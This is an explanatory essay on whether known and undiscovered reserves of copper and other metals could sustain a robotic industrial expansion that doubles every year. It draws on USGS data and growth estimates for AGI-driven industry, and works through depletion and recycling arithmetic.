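# Would scarce minerals and materials limit a fast robotic industrial expansion on Earth before it needed resources from space?

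## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A robotic industrial expansion, sometimes called an "industrial explosion", is growth in which automated factories, mines and power plants build more of themselves without human labour. No such economy exists yet, but researchers who have estimated how fast one could grow mostly expect output to double about once a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply industry roughly a thousandfold. Every added factory would need steel, aluminium, copper and small amounts of many rarer elements, all of which currently come from Earth's crust. If the crust could not supply them fast enough, the expansion would have to slow down, use other materials, or get more from the Moon and the asteroids.

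### How industry could copy itself

Machines already make most of the parts of other machines, but no industry can make people. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) treats this as the main limit on physical growth. A country that doubled its factories tomorrow would have nobody to staff the new ones, so it has little reason to build them. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, industry could manufacture its own workers. Output could then go back into factories, mines, power plants and the robots that run them, and growth would compound.

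Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so the machinery is old, and the missing part is a cheap and competent controller. No single robot would have to reproduce itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes an array of factories that make parts for machines, which in turn make parts for other machines, so that together they can rebuild the whole array.

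### How fast it might grow

At a continuous growth rate of *g* per year, output doubles every ln 2 / *g* years, or about 0.69 / *g*. At a rate of 0.69, therefore, output doubles every year.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a figure near that in two rough ways. One compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. For US manufacturing in 2022 the ratio was about one half, which suggests a doubling time of two years if all the output were new factories and machines. Labour costs and slow construction would lengthen that time, while running plants day and night and better management by AI would shorten it. After adjusting for these factors, they settle on roughly a year or less.

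The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and matches the better workers might do six times as much, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories to build the robots raises that to a year or two, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one year. They put less weight on this estimate and call the whole piece a rough research note. Their appendix ends with a looser figure, "on the order of a few years".

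Binder's technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses government tables of what each US industry buys from the others to find the fastest growth that present production methods allow. The doubling time depends on how hard the plants run and on how many costs he counts.

| Costs counted (each row adds to the one above) | Plants on a wartime schedule | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
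| Robots and computers in place of workers | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| Dearer mining and energy, and time to build | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumption | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The wartime schedule means running around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two columns. By his figures, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in about six weeks. The whole economy takes far longer to double because robots also need buildings, machine tools and power stations.

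The two studies agree partly because Davidson and Hadshar take the idea of comparing factory output with factory value from Binder and a colleague, whom they credit, and because both studies use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Binder also repeated the calculation for 18 industrial countries, assuming free labour. After excluding two with faulty data, he found doubling times between about 1.0 and 1.8 years for the other 16. The doubling time of about a year therefore depends on the method, but not on an oddity of American accounts.

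For comparison, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* puts the doubling time of world output at about 900 years in the farming era and about 15 years since industrialisation. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because there are few autonomous robots today and the machine tools for making more are also scarce.

Davidson and Hadshar also think that growth would speed up, because manufacturers learn as they produce. From learning rates in other industries, they guess that the robot stock would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. They use animals to estimate an upper limit on the speed. Fruit flies, which have brains and act on what they sense, can double their numbers in days, while rats need about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also makes the comparison with fruit flies. Insects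 show that something complicated can be copied quickly in nature, but they are much weaker evidence about smelters and chip plants. Davidson and Hadshar allow that one type of equipment that stays expensive could slow everything else. Later technology might allow doubling in days or weeks, but no accounting data comparable to those behind the yearly figure support this.

All these rates assume that AI could do all the work and that owners and governments would let it build; none is a forecast that this will happen. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he expects regulation to slow deployment. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right,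 but the likelihood matters less for the question about minerals, because we can ask what a yearly doubling would require from the Earth's crust without deciding how probable the doubling is.

### What counts as copper in the ground

People who disagree about whether a metal will run out often cite different quantities with similar names. Copper shows the differences well, and every electrified economy needs it.

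Ore grade is the share of mined rock that is the wanted metal. Binder puts the average copper grade at roughly 2% in 1900 and 0.5% today. At 0.5%, producing a tonne of copper takes at least 200 tonnes of ore.

The standard definitions of how much of a mineral remains in the ground come from the US Geological Survey (USGS). Its geologists classify minerals by how sure they are that the material is there and whether anyone could extract it profitably. Resources are all concentrations that might become worth mining. Geologists call resources identified when they have specific evidence for them, such as drill samples. Other resources are undiscovered, and USGS's *From Maybe to Mineable* (2026) paraphrases a geologist's position on these as "Based on what I know about geology, I think minerals are here." Reserves are the part of the identified resources that a company could mine at a profit with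 today's prices and technology.

*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the USGS's annual summary for the metal, lists reserves of 980 million tonnes, compared with identified resources of 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources of 3.5 billion. Mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025. Dividing reserves by yearly output gives 43 years, but copper won't necessarily run out then, because reserves change. A higher price or a better process turns known but unprofitable rock into reserves, and further drilling does the same for deposits that geologists had only inferred. Reserves can also shrink if prices drop. They include ore that is profitable to extract even where nobody has yet built the facilities to extract it.

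Ordinary rock falls outside all of these categories. Crustal abundance is the average share of an element in the rock of the Earth's crust. For copper, it is a few thousandths of one per cent, roughly a hundredth of the grade in today's mines. USGS files material too poor to be worth mining under "other occurrences" and leaves it out of its resource totals. It says the boundary is uncertain because it depends on what might become feasible. That uncertainty matters especially here because the boundary reflects what people expect mining to cost, and an economy with almost unlimited robot labour would have different costs.

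The last term, in-use stock, is the metal now contained in buildings, machines and infrastructure. Unlike a power plant's fuel, the copper in its generator stays there for decades, and recyclers can recover much of it afterwards. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use. If so, doubling the world's capital on present designs would take about another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of mining at the current rate. Recycling does not remove this need, because scrap from an old machine can replace that machine but cannot also supply a second one.

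### What it would mean to need space

"Running out" could make materials from space necessary in three different senses, which call for different evidence.

The most literal is exhaustion, where industry has used up an element on Earth. Using a metal doesn't destroy its atoms, so exhausting copper would mean that all the copper anyone could reach was already in machines or scattered too thinly in waste to recover. Ordinary rock everywhere contains copper, so this would happen long after the last ore body was mined out.

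In a less demanding sense, the expansion would need resources from space once they cost less than resources from Earth. Copper might still be plentiful, but the next tonne from a poor deposit on Earth could cost more to deliver to a factory than a tonne from an asteroid. Present prices are a bad guide to that comparison, because robots that made asteroid mining cheaper would also make mining on Earth cheaper. Buyers could also switch to other materials. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute in power cable and optical fibre in telecommunications. Copper could therefore become very expensive on Earth without space becoming the sensible place to get it. Mines that opened too slowly could also create a need in this sense, even with ore still in the ground, but only if supply from space could arrive sooner.

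In the remaining sense, a limit other than scarce metal, such as energy, land or waste heat, could push industry into space, where factories would use nearby materials to avoid lifting everything from the ground. Davidson and Hadshar lean towards this view. They expect energy to limit growth before raw materials do, because an Earth that generated much more power than it receives from the Sun would become too hot to live on. They add that growth in the number of robots would eventually have to slow until industry could gather matter and energy from beyond the Earth. In that case, the expansion would use asteroid metal while copper was still plentiful on Earth.

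### Where the disagreement lies

Binder argues that natural resources alone would not prevent the expansion. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow overall growth, and oil is the one resource he expects to run short. The summary of Forethought's podcast interview with him says raw-material scarcity "isn't a hard barrier". Others already see metals as a constraint. In *Copper in the Age of AI*, a study by the market-analysis company S&P Global, Yergin, Pascual and colleagues expect copper demand to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040. S&P Global's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026) projects that supply will be 10 million tonnes short by then, a "systemic risk" to global industries. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, argues that access to energy,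 chips and minerals will determine which countries dominate AI. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, place the constraint further down the supply chain, in power infrastructure, electrical equipment and mineral-processing capacity.

Neither camp's position is as secure as its headline claim suggests. Davidson and Hadshar illustrate their view that energy would be the first limit with 100 trillion humanoid robots running on 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If each robot contained just one kilogram of copper, together they would need 100 billion tonnes, about twenty times the world's identified and undiscovered copper resources combined. Copper ore could not supply that much, but the claim might still hold if the robots used aluminium wiring or if copper were mined from ordinary rock.

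The warnings of shortage mostly concern the rate of mining. Canadian Mining Journal's *Copper surplus masks looming $332B mine shortfall* covers a forecast by the energy research firm BloombergNEF in which copper runs short from 2028. It attributes the shortage to falling ore grades and too little investment in exploration, made worse by slow permits and the average of 17 years that new mines take to reach production. BloombergNEF expects the other nine materials in the forecast to have enough production capacity through 2050. Abundant robot labour would change some of these conditions but not others, above all permits. It would also make demand grow faster. BloombergNEF expects copper consumption to rise 61% between 2026 and 2050, while an economy that doubled every year with its present mix of materials would reach that increase in a little over eight months.

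## How much metal is known and how much may be undiscovered

The shortage forecasts do not establish whether the ground holds enough metal for many more mines. People on both sides of the argument misread the published official figures on how much metal there is.

### What the official figures count

The main public source is USGS's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries*, which has a short sheet on each mineral. This table gives world figures from the 2026 edition, in millions of tonnes of contained metal unless otherwise noted.

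| Material | Mined in 2025 | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1,600 | 87,000 | over 260,000 |
| Bauxite (aluminium ore) | 440 | 29,000 | 55,000 to 75,000 |
| Copper | 23 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Zinc | 13 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Nickel | 3.9 | over 140 | over 350 |
| Rare earths (as oxides) | 0.39 | over 85 | no total |
| Cobalt | 0.31 | 12 | 25 (on land) |
| Tin | 0.29 | over 6 | no total |
| Lithium | 0.29 | 37 | 150 |
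| Platinum-group metals | 0.00036 (platinum and palladium only) | over 0.076 | over 0.1 |

The last column mixes several kinds of estimate. For copper, zinc and cobalt, it shows identified resources. *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) counts only measured and indicated resources, leaving out inferred deposits. *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) gives no figure and describes world resources as "extensive". For iron, bauxite, nickel and the platinum-group metals, USGS gives one total without separating known deposits from suspected ones.

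Iron and aluminium are far more plentiful than the rest. Tuck (2026), in *Iron Ore*, puts world resources at more than 900 billion tonnes of ore, which contain enough iron to last well over a century at today's rate of mining. As a rule of thumb, four tonnes of dried bauxite make one tonne of aluminium (Merrill, 2026, *Bauxite and Alumina*), so bauxite reserves alone would yield about 7 billion tonnes of metal. Smelters produced 74 million tonnes in 2025 (Merrill, 2026, *Aluminum*). The United States and most other large producers also have what Merrill calls "essentially inexhaustible" amounts of aluminium in clays and other materials, though these cannot yet compete with bauxite on cost.

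*Zinc* (Tolcin, 2026) lists identified resources eight times as large as reserves, whereas for copper the ratio is only about one and a half. *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) reports that 54% of nickel resources are in laterites, which are weathered tropical soils and rocks, and cites an estimate of 4.5 billion tonnes more on the sea floor. *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026) places most land resources in the copper deposits of Congo and Zambia and in nickel ores, so cobalt supply depends heavily on demand for copper and nickel. South Africa holds 63,000 of the 76,000 tonnes of platinum-group reserves listed in *Platinum-Group Metals* (Schulte, 2026).

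Despite their name, rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals used in magnets and electronics, are relatively abundant in the crust, but concentrations worth mining are less common than for most other minerals (USGS, 2026). Gulf News' *World's rare earth giants* puts total reserves at over 85 million tonnes. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* lists 44 million tonnes in China and 21 million in Brazil, so the two countries hold about three-quarters of the total.

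These numbers are less certain than they look in a table. USGS specialists compile reserves from governments, company reports and trade journals rather than measuring them. When they find no new data, they may repeat an old figure for years or subtract what mines have produced. For Australia, USGS also uses a national category that is broader than the one mining companies must use when they report to investors. Flanagan lists 100 million tonnes of Australian copper reserves under the broad definition and 27 million under the narrow one. The choice of definition changes the world copper total by the equivalent of about three years of mining.

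Binder's copper figures need a similar correction. His calculation of growth rates puts identified resources at roughly 2.1 billion tonnes, but his later work on how fast solar power could expand uses 1.5 billion. Both numbers are in Flanagan's sheet. Geologists had identified 2.1 billion tonnes by 2015, but mines had already extracted 600 million of them, which left 1.5 billion to mine. Subtracting past production also reduces Binder's total of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which includes undiscovered copper, to 5.0 billion. Since 2015, mines have extracted roughly another 200 million tonnes, but explorers have also found deposits that the assessment does not include.

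Most of the other differences arise because his growth calculation uses the 2025 edition. He puts lithium reserves at 30 million tonnes instead of 37 million, for example, and nickel reserves at 130 million instead of over 140 million. These gaps hardly matter for his argument, because in an economy that doubles every year, raising a reserve from 30 million tonnes to 37 million would support less than four months of extra growth.

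### Why reserves grow while companies mine them

In 1970 the world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves now stand at 980 million. USGS cites these figures to warn against treating reserves as a fixed stock. Estimates of the copper in identified and undiscovered deposits combined have also grown, from 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 to 5.0 billion now.

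Lithium shows the same process over a single year. USGS (2025) listed reserves of 30 million tonnes and measured and indicated resources of 115 million. In the next edition, Jaskula raised these estimates to 37 million and 150 million, even though mines had removed about 290,000 tonnes in 2025. US reserves rose from 1.8 to 4.4 million tonnes.

The explanation is mostly commercial. A company has to pay for drilling before it can call rock a reserve, and it gains little by proving ore it will not mine for forty years. USGS describes reserves as a "working inventory", and companies add to it when they expect to need more. Tolcin reports that crews at the Middle Tennessee zinc mines, idle since November 2023, used the closure to drill for more zinc, germanium and gallium.

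Individual mines do run out. Tolcin attributes most of the 12% fall in US zinc output in 2025 to the Red Dog Mine in Alaska, where ore grades are dropping as the mine nears the end of its life. A small industry can lose all its mines. Rubidium, a soft metal used in atomic clocks and specialty glass, came partly from a mineral called pollucite. The Bikita Mine in Zimbabwe exhausted its pollucite reserves in 2018, and the Sinclair Mine in Australia finished shipping its ore in 2019. Nobody reported producing rubidium in 2025, and refiners have been working through stockpiles. Many countries have rock containing rubidium, but extracting it mostly costs more than buyers would pay. Reserves are replaced only if someone wants the metal enough to pay for the search, and weak demand would be less of a problem in a robotic industrial expansion than it is for rubidium.

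The best-known misreading of reserves grew out of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues used a computer model to explore how population and industry might outrun the Earth's resources. One table divided known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels by yearly use. It listed 308 million short tons of copper (280 million tonnes, matching the USGS figure for 1970), which would last 36 years at constant use, or 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year. Also assuming growing use, tin would last 15 years and zinc 18. By these growing-use estimates, all three metals would have run out before 1993, but world reserves of tin and zinc are now larger than those in the table.

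Critics have unfairly cited these dates as failed predictions ever since. The book's table also has a column that multiplies every reserve by five to allow for discoveries, which makes copper last 48 years. The book also predicted that costs would rise well before the metals physically ran out. Even so, the fivefold allowance was too small for copper. Five times the 1970 reserves is 1.4 billion tonnes, but the copper mined since then plus remaining reserves total 1.7 billion.

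Demand also grew much more slowly than the table assumed. If copper use had grown 4.6% a year from the book's starting point, it would have passed 90 million tonnes a year by 2025, around four times current mine production. Cumulative use since 1970 would have been about 1.9 billion tonnes, more than all the copper that companies have mined or proved in that time. Higher demand would surely have led them to prove more. But the pessimists of 1972 were wrong partly because growth slowed, and it would not slow in a robotic industrial expansion.

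### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that when a metal becomes scarce and expensive, people look for more of it, use less and find substitutes, and often end up better supplied than before. In 1980 he challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted widespread shortages, to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices.

Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population rose by about 800 million during the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost more than half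 its real value.

The result is evidence against the idea that population growth must quickly make metals more expensive. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because prices over ten years reflect booms and slumps as much as geology. Prices were high in 1980 after the inflation of the 1970s. The price of tin fell partly because an international cartel that had been propping it up collapsed in 1985. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had continued until 2011, when China was buying metals on a huge scale, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

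The bet also did not test how much metal is in the ground. Prices can fall even as the best ores run out, if mining methods improve faster than ore grades decline. They can also rise while plenty of ore is left, if mines open too slowly.

The bet is limited as evidence about rapid growth mainly because demand grew slowly during the period it covered. World copper mining grew by roughly a fifth in the 1980s. An economy doubling every year would grow by that much in about three months. In Simon's mechanism, high prices lead people to look for ore and build mines, or to redesign products to do without the metal. Each of these steps takes time, and people had plenty of it in the 1980s. Machines might do the same work much faster, but the bet provides no evidence about that.

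### Copper that nobody has found yet

Flanagan's figure of 3.5 billion tonnes of undiscovered copper comes from a 2019 USGS assessment by Hammarstrom, Zientek and colleagues, which gives estimates as of 2015. It covers the two types of deposit that supply about four-fifths of the world's copper. In porphyry deposits, hot fluids from cooling magma have scattered copper minerals through a large body of rock. In sediment-hosted deposits, copper has collected in particular layers of sedimentary rock, as in the copper belt of Congo and Zambia.

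The method has three parts. Geologists first map the areas where the rocks would permit a given type of deposit. They then estimate how many undiscovered deposits each area holds, giving a low number with a 90% chance that at least that many exist, a middle number, and a high number with a 10% chance that at least that many exist. A computer then simulates each area thousands of times. In each run, it draws a number of deposits from the geologists' estimates and assigns each deposit a tonnage and a grade based on known deposits of the same type. The published estimate of undiscovered metal is the average over all the runs.

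So estimates of undiscovered metal rest on expert judgement and on the assumption that undiscovered deposits resemble known ones. USGS scientists make the second point explicitly in *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources* (2026), which presents a new compilation of data on known deposits because the accuracy of such assessments depends on those data. The lithium data cover 73 deposits in pegmatite, a coarse-grained rock, with a median size of 21.2 million tonnes and a median grade of 1.12% lithium oxide. A deposit with both median values would hold about 240,000 tonnes of lithium oxide.

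For copper, the assumption could bias the total upwards. Explorers tend to find large, rich deposits first, so the ones they have missed may be smaller or poorer than those already found. But the assessment also leaves out the less important deposit types and covers porphyry copper only to a depth of about a kilometre, which lowers the total. Hammarstrom and colleagues were estimating how much copper is in the ground, and did not mean that companies could mine all 3.5 billion tonnes at a profit.

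Donald Singer, a geologist who developed much of this method at USGS, examined the question again in *Future Copper Resources* (2017). Binder cites him alongside USGS for a total of 5 to 6 billion tonnes of copper, discovered and undiscovered. Singer and his colleagues had earlier counted porphyry deposits per unit of area in well-explored regions, which experts can use to check their guesses about poorly explored ones. His total does not independently confirm the USGS estimate, because he also reasons from known deposits to unknown ones.

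In *Earth's Copper Resources Estimated from Tectonic Diffusion of Porphyry Copper Deposits* (2008), Kesler and Wilkinson used a different method, starting from the ages of known porphyry deposits. These deposits form a few kilometres underground. Over millions of years, uplift and erosion bring them to the surface, where further erosion destroys them. Very young deposits are rare at the surface because most are still buried, and very old ones are rare because most have eroded away.

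Kesler and Wilkinson simulated this history. In their model, deposits form at a steady rate, and at each time step every deposit randomly moves up, moves down or stays where it is. They adjusted the rates until the ages of the simulated deposits at the surface matched the real ones. The model gave the number of deposits at every depth, including those that no explorer could have seen. They estimated that about 126,000 porphyry deposits had formed in roughly the past half-billion years, that erosion had destroyed some 78,000 of them, and that about 48,000 remained.

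One estimate, based on the average copper content of known deposits and scaled up to include other deposit types, is that deposits throughout the crust contain about 300 billion tonnes of copper. Some 89 billion tonnes would be within 3.3 kilometres of the surface, about eighteen times the 5.0 billion tonnes that USGS counts as identified or undiscovered.

Kesler and Wilkinson's copper estimate depends on assumptions that drilling has barely tested. It treats deposits as forming at a steady rate and moving at random, but both processes depend on where tectonic plates collide. Known deposits are also probably larger than typical ones, which would inflate the total. Correcting for size would not easily close the gap between known and estimated copper, however. If the average buried deposit held only a fifth as much copper as they assumed, the top 3.3 kilometres of the crust would still contain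 about 18 billion tonnes.

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from depth. USGS estimated what explorers might find in the kind of ground they already search, while Kesler and Wilkinson estimated what the crust contains. Their model does not show where to drill, and an ore body two kilometres down with no trace at the surface is difficult to find. The USGS figure of 5.0 billion tonnes is therefore more useful for the next few decades of ordinary mining. An economy with vast numbers of drilling machines could probably find more than that, though even Kesler and Wilkinson's full 89 billion tonnes would add only about four doublings.

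### Michaux's argument about replacing fossil fuels

Simon Michaux, a mining engineer at the Geological Survey of Finland, has made the most widely discussed case that reserves are too small. In a 2021 report and later papers and talks, he estimated how much metal the world would need to replace its whole fossil-fuel system once. He counted existing vehicles and power stations, assumed that electric or hydrogen vehicles and non-fossil generators would replace them, and added batteries to cover periods with little wind or sun.

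Michaux estimated that one generation of equipment would need about 4.6 billion tonnes of copper, when reserves at the time were 880 million tonnes. It would also need about 940 million tonnes each of nickel and lithium, roughly ten times the nickel reserves and forty times the lithium reserves. Mining that much lithium at the 2019 rate would take nearly 10,000 years. He concluded that the world could not carry out the transition as governments imagined it, and would have to use much less energy or develop different technology.

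Michaux's critics, among them the Dutch energy researcher Auke Hoekstra and the writer Nafeez Ahmed, objected mainly to his assumptions about batteries. His best-known figures assume enough storage to replace four weeks of wind and solar output, nearly all of it in lithium-ion batteries. Studies of electricity systems generally use batteries to cover gaps of hours. For longer gaps they use extra generating capacity, links between regions, hydropower or stored fuels such as hydrogen, because electricity from a battery that discharges only a few times a year is very expensive.

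The amount of lithium needed depends heavily on how much electricity batteries must store. The world uses about 85 terawatt-hours of electricity a day, and a lithium-ion battery contains around 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour. Storing four weeks of electricity would therefore take about 240 million tonnes of lithium, more than the 150 million tonnes of resources in Jaskula's sheet. Storing twelve hours would take about 4 million tonnes, a ninth of present reserves. Michaux's conclusion about lithium is badly wrong unless his storage assumption is right, and I know of no electricity planner who proposes four weeks of batteries.

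Critics also objected that Michaux assumed a particular battery chemistry in advance. Nickel and cobalt dominate his totals only if batteries contain them, and Ewing notes that cobalt-free iron-phosphorus batteries already hold a significant share of the Chinese market. Michaux answered part of the criticism in a 2024 bulletin of the Geological Survey of Finland by repeating the calculation with storage ranging from six hours to twelve weeks.

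Other studies have been more optimistic, partly because they asked narrower questions. *Future Demand for Electricity Generation Materials under Different Climate Mitigation Scenarios* (Wang, Hausfather and colleagues, 2023) examined 75 scenarios for limiting climate change and found that reserves could supply enough material for the power stations in all of them. It left out batteries and vehicles, which account for most of the lithium demand in Michaux's estimate. The Energy Transitions Commission, a group of energy companies and researchers, included both in 2023 and estimated that the transition would need 6.5 billion tonnes of materials by 2050, about 95% of it steel, aluminium and copper. It judged resources sufficient and expected the difficulty to be opening mines quickly enough.

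For the energy transition, the critics' argument is stronger than Michaux's. A robotic industrial expansion is a harder case because it would not stop after replacing one energy system. With present designs, it would need Michaux's total of 4.6 billion tonnes of copper in under three doublings. Replies that only reduce his total are less convincing at that scale, because cutting the copper in every machine by a factor of ten would allow only a little over three more doublings.

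Reserves can grow, but in the past they have grown much more slowly than a fast expansion would require. Between 1970 and 2024, companies added about 1.4 billion tonnes to copper reserves, counting both the copper they mined and the net increase in reserves. That is about 26 million tonnes a year. One doubling of the world's capital would need about 800 million tonnes, or roughly thirty years of additions at that rate. If capital doubled every year, companies would have to add reserves about thirty times as fast in the first year and sixty times as fast in the second.

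The argument from substitution is stronger. Michaux's totals are based on particular designs of batteries, motors and cables, and an economy rebuilding itself every year would have many chances to change those designs. Where aluminium can replace copper as a conductor, designers can draw on bauxite reserves, which would yield about seven times as much metal as copper reserves contain, not counting the aluminium in clays.

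## How many doublings a fixed stock allows

If demand for copper grew 3% a year, a stock seven times as large as today's reserves would last about 50 years longer than those reserves. If demand doubled every year, the larger stock would outlast the reserves by less than three years. The same arithmetic applies to every metal.

### The depletion formula

Suppose mines now produce *P* tonnes a year and their output grows at a continuous rate *r*. After *t* years they produce *P*e^(*rt*) tonnes a year. Adding up everything they produce between now and year *T* gives (*P*/*r*)(e^(*rT*) − 1). A fixed stock *Q* runs out when that total equals *Q*, so

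*T* = ln(1 + *rQ*/*P*) / *r*

The physicist Albert Bartlett derived this formula in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978) and called *T* the "exponential expiration time". He later learned that R. T. Robiscoe had published it in 1973. *The Limits to Growth* must have used something equivalent even earlier, because the formula gives the book's figure of 21 years for copper at 4.6% growth when applied to its 36 years at constant use.

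For copper, *P* is 23 million tonnes. A growth rate of 3% is close to the historical pace. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016) estimate in *Mineral Resources* that production has doubled about every 25 years. Yearly doubling means *r* = 0.69.

| Copper stock (billion tonnes) | Years at constant output | Years at 3% growth | Years at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (0.98) | 43 | 27 | 4.9 |
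| Identified and undiscovered resources (5.0) | 217 | 67 | 7.2 |
| Kesler and Wilkinson's estimate for the top 3.3 km of crust (89) | 3,900 | 159 | 11.4 |
| A thousand times present reserves (980) | 43,000 | 238 | 14.9 |

Some studies put resources at 5.6 billion tonnes, a figure that includes past production. Using it would raise the times in the second row to 71 years at 3% growth and 7.4 years at yearly doubling. An error of 600 million tonnes therefore changes the result by about two months in a fast expansion.

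The last row shows why the size of the stock matters so little. When *rQ*/*P* is much larger than 1, multiplying the stock by *k* adds about ln *k* / *r* years, which is the time it takes to grow by a factor of *k*. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a stock a thousand times as large lasts about ten doublings longer. That is more than two centuries at 3% growth, but only ten years at yearly doubling.

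Differences in how long the reserves of each metal would last shrink in the same way. At today's rate of mining, reserves would last 54 years for iron, about 130 for lithium and about 220 for rare earths. If output of each doubled every year, the reserves would last 5.3, 6.5 and 7.2 years, respectively.

The growth rate matters more than the size of the stock. In Binder's slower case, people consume some of the output and the economy doubles every 2.2 years, which would extend the 7.2 years in the second row to about 13. If the economy doubled every year, finding twice as much copper would add only one year.

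The amount of ore left would also give little warning of a shortage. If extraction doubled every year, mines would extract slightly more each year than in all the earlier years of the expansion combined. One year before they exhausted today's reserves, more than half of the metal would still be in the ground.

None of these dates is a forecast, especially those in the first row. The International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper* reports that reserves have averaged 38 years of production since 1960, because companies kept adding to them. If production doubled every year, reserves would also have to double every year to maintain that ratio.

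### Starting from the copper already in use

The table assumes that copper production, rather than the world's stock of machines, doubles every year from its present level. Mines now supply an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, so their output is small compared with the copper already in buildings, cables and equipment. If production doubled every year from 23 million tonnes, mines would take about four years to supply as much copper as is in use today. Doubling all the world's equipment in the first year would require that much copper within the year.

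Let *S* be the in-use stock. Doubling it *n* times with the same designs takes *S*(2^*n* − 1) tonnes of new metal, so a supply *Q* allows log₂(1 + *Q*/*S*) doublings. This is the depletion formula with *rS* in place of present mine output.

With Binder's figure of 800 million tonnes in use, doubling the stock in a year would take about 35 times today's mine output. Reserves would cover slightly more than one doubling, and all identified and undiscovered resources would cover fewer than three. If mines could expand production that fast, these resources would run out more than four years earlier than the mine-output calculation suggests.

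Only about two-thirds of the copper mined by 2015 was still in use that year, whereas Binder assumes that nearly all mined copper is. The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) reports an estimate by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute of 441 million tonnes in use in 2015, and Meinert and colleagues count 658 million tonnes mined by then. The institute's models imply that the stock in use grew by about 14 million tonnes in 2015 and 9 million in 2020. If it has kept growing at a similar pace, it is now around 550 million tonnes, and doubling it in a year would take about 24 times today's mine output.

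A robotic industrial expansion also would not have to copy everything, because mines, smelters, factories, power plants and robots can reproduce themselves without more kitchens or family cars. In the International Copper Association's *The Long-Term Availability of Copper* (2018), power grids account for 45% of copper use, construction for 20%, transport and appliances for 12.5% each, and other products, such as coins and cookware, for the rest. Flanagan attributes only 7% of US copper use to industrial machinery and equipment. But a self-copying industry would need much more copper than its machinery contains, because it would also need wiring, transformers and power lines.

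Nobody seems to have measured how much copper such an industry would contain, so the last column below uses a tenth of the in-use stock purely as an illustration.

| Copper supply (billion tonnes) | Doublings if 800 million tonnes are in use | Doublings if 550 million tonnes are in use | Doublings of an industrial core with 55 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (0.98) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
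| Identified and undiscovered resources (5.0) | 2.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Top 3.3 km of crust (89) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

If the core held a third of the copper in use instead of a tenth, resources would allow just under five doublings.

Starting with a smaller core allows more doublings, but it does not make the final industry much larger. Extracting all 5.0 billion tonnes would raise the world's in-use copper about tenfold, however people divided it between factories and homes. If all the extracted copper went to the core in the last column, that core could grow about 90-fold. Adding the copper already in use in the rest of the economy would increase this by only another tenth. To grow much further with the same deposits, industry would need designs that use less copper.

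### What scrap can supply

Recycling worn-out machines yields at most enough metal to replace them, so the faster an economy grows, the smaller the share of its metal that scrap can provide.

Suppose all goods last *L* years and the amount of metal going into new goods grows at a rate *r*. The goods that wear out today were made *L* years ago, when factories used e^(−*rL*) times as much metal. So even if recyclers recovered all of that metal, scrap could supply only a share e^(−*rL*) of what factories need now.

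If demand grows 3% a year, recycling can supply at most 97% of the metal for goods that last one year and 55% for goods that last twenty. If demand doubles every year, the limit is 50% for one-year goods and about one part in a million for twenty-year goods, so mines would have to supply practically all the metal for long-lived equipment.

Copper use is still growing slowly enough for scrap to meet much of the demand. In 2020, according to the International Copper Association's *Stocks and Flows*, products containing 23.2 million tonnes of copper entered use and products containing 13.7 million tonnes were discarded. Perfect recycling could have supplied 59% of the copper in the new products. Recyclers collected 5.9 million tonnes, or 43% of the copper in discarded products.

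Grosse (2010), in *Is recycling “part of the solution”?*, works out how long recycling can postpone depletion. If consumption grows at a steady rate and recyclers recover a constant share of waste, demand for newly mined metal grows at the same rate from a lower starting level. Recycling therefore delays the point at which demand reaches any given level by a fixed number of years.

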